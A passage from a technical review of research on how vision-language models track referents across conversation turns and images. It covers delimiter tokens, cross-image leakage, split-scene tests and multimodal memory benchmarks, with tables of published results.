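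Repeating the question after the image restored Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench to 35.0%, but a short cue in the same place raised it only to 29.2%. In the conversation with the mugs, "what colour is mine?" would be in the better position, after the photo, but it wouldn't repeat that the mug is on the left. That description comes before the image tokens, so the model would have to attend back to the first turn or rely on information from it encoded in the photo's states.

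The tokens of a later image can hold facts from the conversation that aren't visible in the image. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image, a question and a second copy of the image, then let the answer position read only the second copy and the cue "Answer:". This recovered 81–103% of the accuracy gain that the normal prompt gave over the cue alone. In Qwen2.5-VL models, a second image of pure noise still raised accuracy by 21.1 to 33.4 points. The gain largely disappeared when the added tokens couldn't attend to the earlier image and question, so the useful information must have come from there. But the test forced the models to depend on the second image's tokens, so it doesn't show how often they would do so otherwise.

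### Robots that encode the target and pick up another

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They found that a probe can read information in these networks that rarely determines their behaviour. In many robot datasets, a given scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone.

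The researchers kept each scene the same but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. Two of the policies also controlled real robots, which went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. Yet in these two policies, linear probes on the instruction tokens identified the requested object almost perfectly.

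The policies were somewhat sensitive to language. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered one policy's success on the original tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. But by a measure based on attention, the instruction tokens contributed less to the movements than the images or the robot's own state did. In one example, attention from the name of the new object stayed on the old object. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

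The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because the instruction tokens contain the object's name. A probe on those tokens can succeed by detecting the name, even if the policy never links it to anything in the picture. A successful probe on "mine is the one on the left" would likewise be weak evidence that the model had found the mug. Song and colleagues probed the objects' own tokens, where a correct reading requires linking the text to the picture, and showed that changing those tokens' states changed the answer.

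### What a test across turns would need

Nobody appears to have published a test that probes an image from the second turn for an object described in the first. Song and colleagues used single prompts. In one version of their overhearing study, Wang and colleagues put the text of each round before its picture, but they also used a single prompt and measured only the answers.

The closest test in a real conversation also measured only answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the question whole but split a picture into layers, such as the background and single objects, and showed them over several turns. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.6% with the complete picture in one turn, 34.0% with all the layers in one turn and 20.8% with one layer per turn. When the complete picture followed at the end, it scored 64.9%. The model can therefore still use an image that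 arrives late, but the scores don't show whether the earlier turns changed how it encoded that image.

Turn markers alone may matter little. When Shi and colleagues replaced an image after the model had reasoned about it, adding the markers without a meaningful request hardly changed accuracy. A bigger difference is that Song's prompts were questions or instructions, which gave the model a task when it processed the image. "Mine is the one on the left" is only a statement, so the model may not mark anything until the user makes a request.

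A test with the mugs could use three versions of the first turn, followed by the same reply from the assistant and the same photo:

| First turn | Left mug | Right mug |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine is the one on the left" | referent | other |
| "Mine is the one on the right" | other | referent |
| "Mine isn't the one on the left" | other | referent |

The first two versions form a matched pair in which each mug gets both labels, so neither its colour nor its side predicts the label. A researcher would train the probe on these two versions and test it on the third, using new photos. A probe that had only learned which side the text mentions would pick the mug on the left, while one that had learned which mug is the user's would pick the one on the right.

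The next step would be to use the first version, ask "what colour is mine?" after the photo, and move the mark from the left mug to the right with a steering vector. If the model then answered "green", the mark can control the answer. A second test would leave the mark in place and block everything after the photo from attending to the text before it. If the model still answers "red" after the first version and "green" after the second, the photo's own states encode whose mug is whose.

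## Choosing among several earlier images and regions

Suppose the user sends two photos. The first shows the red mug on the left and the green mug on the right, and the second, a few turns later, shows a blue mug on the left and a yellow one on the right. To answer "what colour is the left mug in the first photo?", the model has to find the right photo as well as the right mug. Each wrong answer points to a different failure:

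| Answer | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Red | found the right mug |
| Blue | looked on the right side of the wrong photo |
| Green | looked on the wrong side of the right photo |
| "Red and blue" | combined the two photos |

By "right side" in the second row, the table means the side the user asked about, the left.

### Markers between images

VLMs mark off images with delimiter tokens. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 put one special token before each image and another after it, while LLaVA-OneVision uses line breaks. Turn markers also separate images sent in different messages, but not images sent in the same message.

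Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, removed the delimiters from prompts with several images. Plots of attention weights in Qwen2.5-VL-3B show that image tokens normally attend mostly to earlier tokens of the same image, but this pattern disappeared without delimiters. Accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a benchmark of questions about several images, fell from 59.9% to 53.5%. Replacing the delimiters with other special tokens gave 53.9%, so the model needs the particular delimiters it was trained with. The paper describes the loss from removing delimiters as about ten points, but these scores differ by about six.

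The researchers explain the effect by splitting a head's output at token *i* into two parts, where *D* is the set of delimiter positions:

$$o_i = \sum_{d \in D} a_{id}\, v_d + \sum_{j \notin D} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Tokens in the third image attend mainly to that image's delimiter, which contributed about 15 times as much to their output as the second image's delimiter and 30 times as much as the first's. All the tokens of one image therefore receive nearly the same extra vector, which works like a tag. Feng and Steinhardt found similar tags on paired words, but the evidence here is weaker because Lee and colleagues didn't swap the tags of two images to see whether "the first image" would then refer to the second.

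They strengthened the tags by multiplying the delimiters' hidden states by a factor greater than one in a few, mostly early, layers. This roughly halved the attention from the third image to the first two and hardly changed attention within the third. The table shows accuracy before and after the change.

| Model | Mantis-Eval | MuirBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.9 → 63.1 | 37.3 → 42.4 |
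| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.7 → 69.1 | 45.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.2 → 70.1 | 53.1 → 53.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 → 69.1 | 36.9 → 36.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.2 → 64.1 | 35.0 → 35.4 |

Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so the gains there amount to one more correct answer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and seven more for the 3B model. MuirBench has 2,600 questions, which makes the 5.1-point gain there more convincing, but InternVL3-8B gained nothing. InternVL3-78B had the highest Mantis-Eval score with the method, 76.5%. Scaling the prompt's first token, an ordinary attention sink, raised the 3B model's score only to 60.4%, so the benefit depends on which token is scaled.

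Each of these tests used a single prompt. The test most like a conversation put four examples, each with an image, question and answer, before the tested question. In that test, scaling the delimiters raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.9 points.

### Content from the wrong image

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models 500 pairs of images from VisMin, a dataset in which the two images in each pair differ in one small respect. The models had to caption a target image from each pair by choosing among the correct caption, the other image's caption and a caption that combined both. In the control runs, the models saw only the target image. No earlier text described the images, so the models couldn't take the answer from the conversation.

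Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when it saw one image, but with two images its probabilities for all three captions centred near one third, as expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the merged caption more often when it saw both images.

Qwen3-VL-8B made a different error. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.7%, although it chose the merged caption less often than before. Since there were only three options, it must have chosen the other image's caption at least eight points more often. With the mugs, it would have answered "blue" rather than "red and blue". Park and colleagues call both errors cross-image information leakage, but confusing which photo the user means is a different problem from blending the photos together.

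One suggested explanation is that attention between images mixes their internal states. The causal mask rules this out for the first image, because its tokens cannot attend to later ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL's answer places a man on a bicycle in both images, although only the second shows one. This mistake must have arisen in the question or answer tokens, which can attend to both images.

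A comparison of internal states gives only weak support for mixing. Park and colleagues averaged each image's final states and measured how similar the averages were. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean similarity rose from 0.340 when the model processed images separately to 0.366 when it processed them together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it barely changed, from 0.336 to 0.335, although this model did choose more merged captions. The comparison is also limited because later tokens can't attend to an image token's final state.

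Their remedy, FOCUS, runs the model once for each of the *N* images with noise added to all the others, and once with noise added to every image. It then combines the logits:

$$\ell_{\text{final}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}})$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the noise's own influence. On Winoground, the model matches two captions to two images and earns a point on the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. FOCUS raised Qwen3-VL-32B's image score from 54.8% to 70.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

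Handling images one at a time lowers accuracy. On the MIRB benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.2% when it wrote a separate response about each image and then answered from those responses, compared with 50.5% when it was given all the images together and 52.3% with FOCUS. The separate responses evidently leave out much of the information needed to compare the images later.

### One scene in several pieces

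The pictures in a conversation can also be parts of one scene. In their split-picture experiment, Teja and colleagues split 93 scenes into layers, each on its own full-size transparent canvas, so stacking the layers restores the original picture. They also wrote 300 questions and split each into three to six parts. They could then break up the question, the scene or both, and deliver the pieces in one turn or over several.

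The 11 open-weight models averaged 60.4% accuracy when given the complete question and the complete picture. The table shows their average accuracy when either the question or the picture was split and the other stayed whole.

| Delivery | Question split | Scene split |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one turn | 56.3% | 41.7% |
| One piece per turn | 46.0% | 31.6% |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 53.0% | 41.5% |
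| One piece per turn, then the complete version | 66.8% | 65.9% |

In the first row, the model receives everything at once, so the losses there don't come from losing track of the conversation. Splitting the question lowered the score by 4.1 points, and splitting the scene lowered it by 18.7. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered it by about ten more points in both cases. The paper's title, *Composition, Not Conversation*, plays down this second loss, which for questions is larger than the loss from splitting.

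Repeating the earlier layers at each turn removed the second loss for scenes, so the models probably had difficulty using layers from several turns back. The lower accuracy when the useful layers came early (26.5%) rather than late (41.0%) also suggests this. Pairing each part of the question with the layers it concerned didn't help, with 34.4% accuracy against 36.5% for mismatched pairs.

Splitting the scene may lower accuracy partly because the layers look unusual, with a single object on an empty canvas. The researchers argue against this explanation because accuracy fell by only 1.7 points when they showed all the layers next to the complete picture. But in that condition a model could ignore the layers and rely on the complete picture.

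When the layers arrived in one turn, scores fell by 12.6 points on questions about a single object and by 25.9 points on questions about relations between objects. Asking for the colour of a mug in the first photo is closer to the single-object case, while asking which of two photos has the larger mug would require a comparison across images.

Models also often failed to identify which images supported their answers. Given the complete picture and all the numbered layers, the open-weight models answered 58.7% of questions correctly but named exactly the right set of layers only 14.1% of the time.

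Splitting the picture into layers and spreading them over several turns only slightly lowered the scores of the strongest model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It scored 86.2% with the complete picture, 85.0% with all the layers in one turn and 83.6% with one layer per turn. Unlike the open-weight models, it graded its own answers, but that should affect the three scores about equally.

The multi-turn tests still allow a shortcut. Models gave many of their correct answers before receiving the layers that supported them, though the paper's figures for this share vary from just under 30% to 39%. The models may have guessed from the question and from what such scenes usually contain, so part of their apparent resistance to splitting isn't due to remembering images.

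### Regions carried from one turn to the next

In a single image, later questions can refer to regions that the model found earlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RegionReasoner*, built RegionDial-Bench to test this. They took images from two existing datasets, each with several human-written descriptions of objects, and turned the descriptions into dialogues of up to seven rounds. In one example, the model must first draw a box around the man in the blue shirt. The next question is who is next to that man, but it identifies him by the coordinates of the box instead of a description.

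During testing, these coordinates come from the model's own earlier answer. If the model boxed the wrong man, the next question refers to the wrong part of the picture. The table shows average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Model | RefCOCO+, rounds 1 / 4 / 7 | RefCOCOg, rounds 1 / 4 / 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5 / 36.5 / 25.9 | 63.9 / 37.9 / 33.8 |
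| VisionReasoner-7B | 88.3 / 64.2 / 47.0 | 85.0 / 69.3 / 72.5 |
| RegionReasoner-7B | 89.3 / 69.6 / 64.7 | 87.1 / 68.6 / 75.0 |

RegionReasoner, which the researchers trained for this task, had the best averages over all rounds, 80.7 and 78.2. They attribute the decline in later rounds to errors that build up. Wrong boxes surely do some harm, but the scores don't show how much. On RefCOCOg, the two better models did better in round seven than in round four, which we wouldn't expect if errors built up steadily. The rounds also use different sets of images. All 715 RefCOCO+ images have a first round, but only 85 have a seventh, and a picture with seven described objects is probably more crowded. The paper doesn't report a run of the same dialogues with the correct earlier boxes, which would isolate the effect of the model's mistakes.

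Training rewarded RegionReasoner for writing the earlier box's coordinates in its reasoning. With this reward, its average on RefCOCO+ dialogues was 78.9, compared with 74.8 without it, while its score on single questions rose only from 87.9 to 88.6. However, the scores without the reward are identical to VisionReasoner's. If they are that model's scores, some of the gain may come from training on dialogues rather than the reward, because VisionReasoner was trained on single questions.

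The model needs the image to draw the right box, but it may not need the earlier conversation. The current question already contains the coordinates, so the model doesn't have to link "him" or "the first man" to an earlier turn. Some questions also include a full description, as in "standing dog, next to" a given box, and the model could then find the dog without using the box.

### Fetching old pictures from a memory store

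Conversations that last for weeks can become too long to fit in the prompt. Some assistants therefore keep old messages and pictures in a database, search it for each new question and give the model only the best matches. The model has to encode these matches again, which it doesn't have to do for the entries that remain when only part of the KV cache is dropped. It therefore loses any pointer to the left mug that its old internal states contained. It has to identify the mug again from the stored messages and pictures, or from text alone if the assistant stores captions instead of pictures.

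Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEye*, measured what captions leave out. Their benchmark has 371 questions about 438 images spread over 221 sessions. To limit text shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer from the relevant dialogue alone, and revised or removed those it could answer from very short captions. They also checked that a model could answer the questions when given the right image and context, so that failures would reflect memory problems.

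The table compares two versions of the same retrieval system, both using GPT-5.4 mini. One stored detailed captions written by GPT-5.2, and the other stored the original images. A language model scored the free-form answers from 0 to 1.

| Question | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One stored fact, telling similar objects apart | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| One stored fact, fine detail such as small text | 0.33 | 0.64 |
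| Latest state after changes, scene as a whole | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Latest state after changes, telling similar objects apart | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Images worked much better than captions for details, but captions worked better when the user's situation had changed. The last two rows appear to rest on only about ten questions each, and images did slightly better on multiple-choice versions of the final group. Still, the researchers found a plausible reason why captions sometimes did better. The image-based system often retrieved pictures on the right topic but missed the newest one. If the user had replaced the red mug with a white one, a search for "my mug" could return the old photo because it matches the words as well as the new one does.

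Retrieval with the original images had the best overall scores, 0.494 on free-form answers and 61.8% on multiple choice. The corresponding caption-based system scored 0.391 and 54.8%.

*MemRR* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on references whose wording changes. In one example, a user first calls a shop "the store with the green sign" and later calls it the place where they bought a sandwich last month. The benchmark has 2,271 questions about ten simulated users. The users' histories average 464 turns, 111 images and about 1.1 million tokens, and a question can require evidence from up to 12 sessions.

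The researchers tested models that received the whole history, with images shrunk to fit, separately from systems that retrieved parts of it. They again graded answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | What it had available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | whole history | 0.589 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole history | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.5 | whole history | 0.468 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | whole history | 0.387 |
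| RAG-Anything with Gemini 2.5 Flash | retrieved memories | 0.269 |

Kimi K3 had the best score with the whole history, and RAG-Anything had the best among the memory systems. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both use the same model. That model scored 0.118 lower with retrieval, a much smaller gap than the one between RAG-Anything and Kimi K3. Storing images didn't reliably help, since several image-based memory systems scored below the text-based ones.

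To test how much the images mattered, the researchers gave two models only the sessions that contained the evidence. The models earned at least partial credit on 86.9% of questions with the images, 56.7% with captions instead, and 38.8% with the dialogue text alone. Models can therefore answer a substantial share of the benchmark at least partly from the text. With text alone, they earned some credit on 71.3% of questions about the user's preferences, the highest share for any question type, and on 31.9% of questions that require identifying a particular object.

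Keeping track of one referent as its description and state changed was the hardest task for both kinds of system. Models with the whole history averaged 0.279 on it and memory systems 0.118. Scores also fell as the evidence spread over more sessions, from 0.507 to 0.071 for models with the whole history. Those models had every session in the prompt, so a failed database search can't explain their decline. Questions that draw on many sessions may also require harder reasoning, such as counting or ordering events, and the benchmark doesn't separate this from the difficulty of finding the referent.
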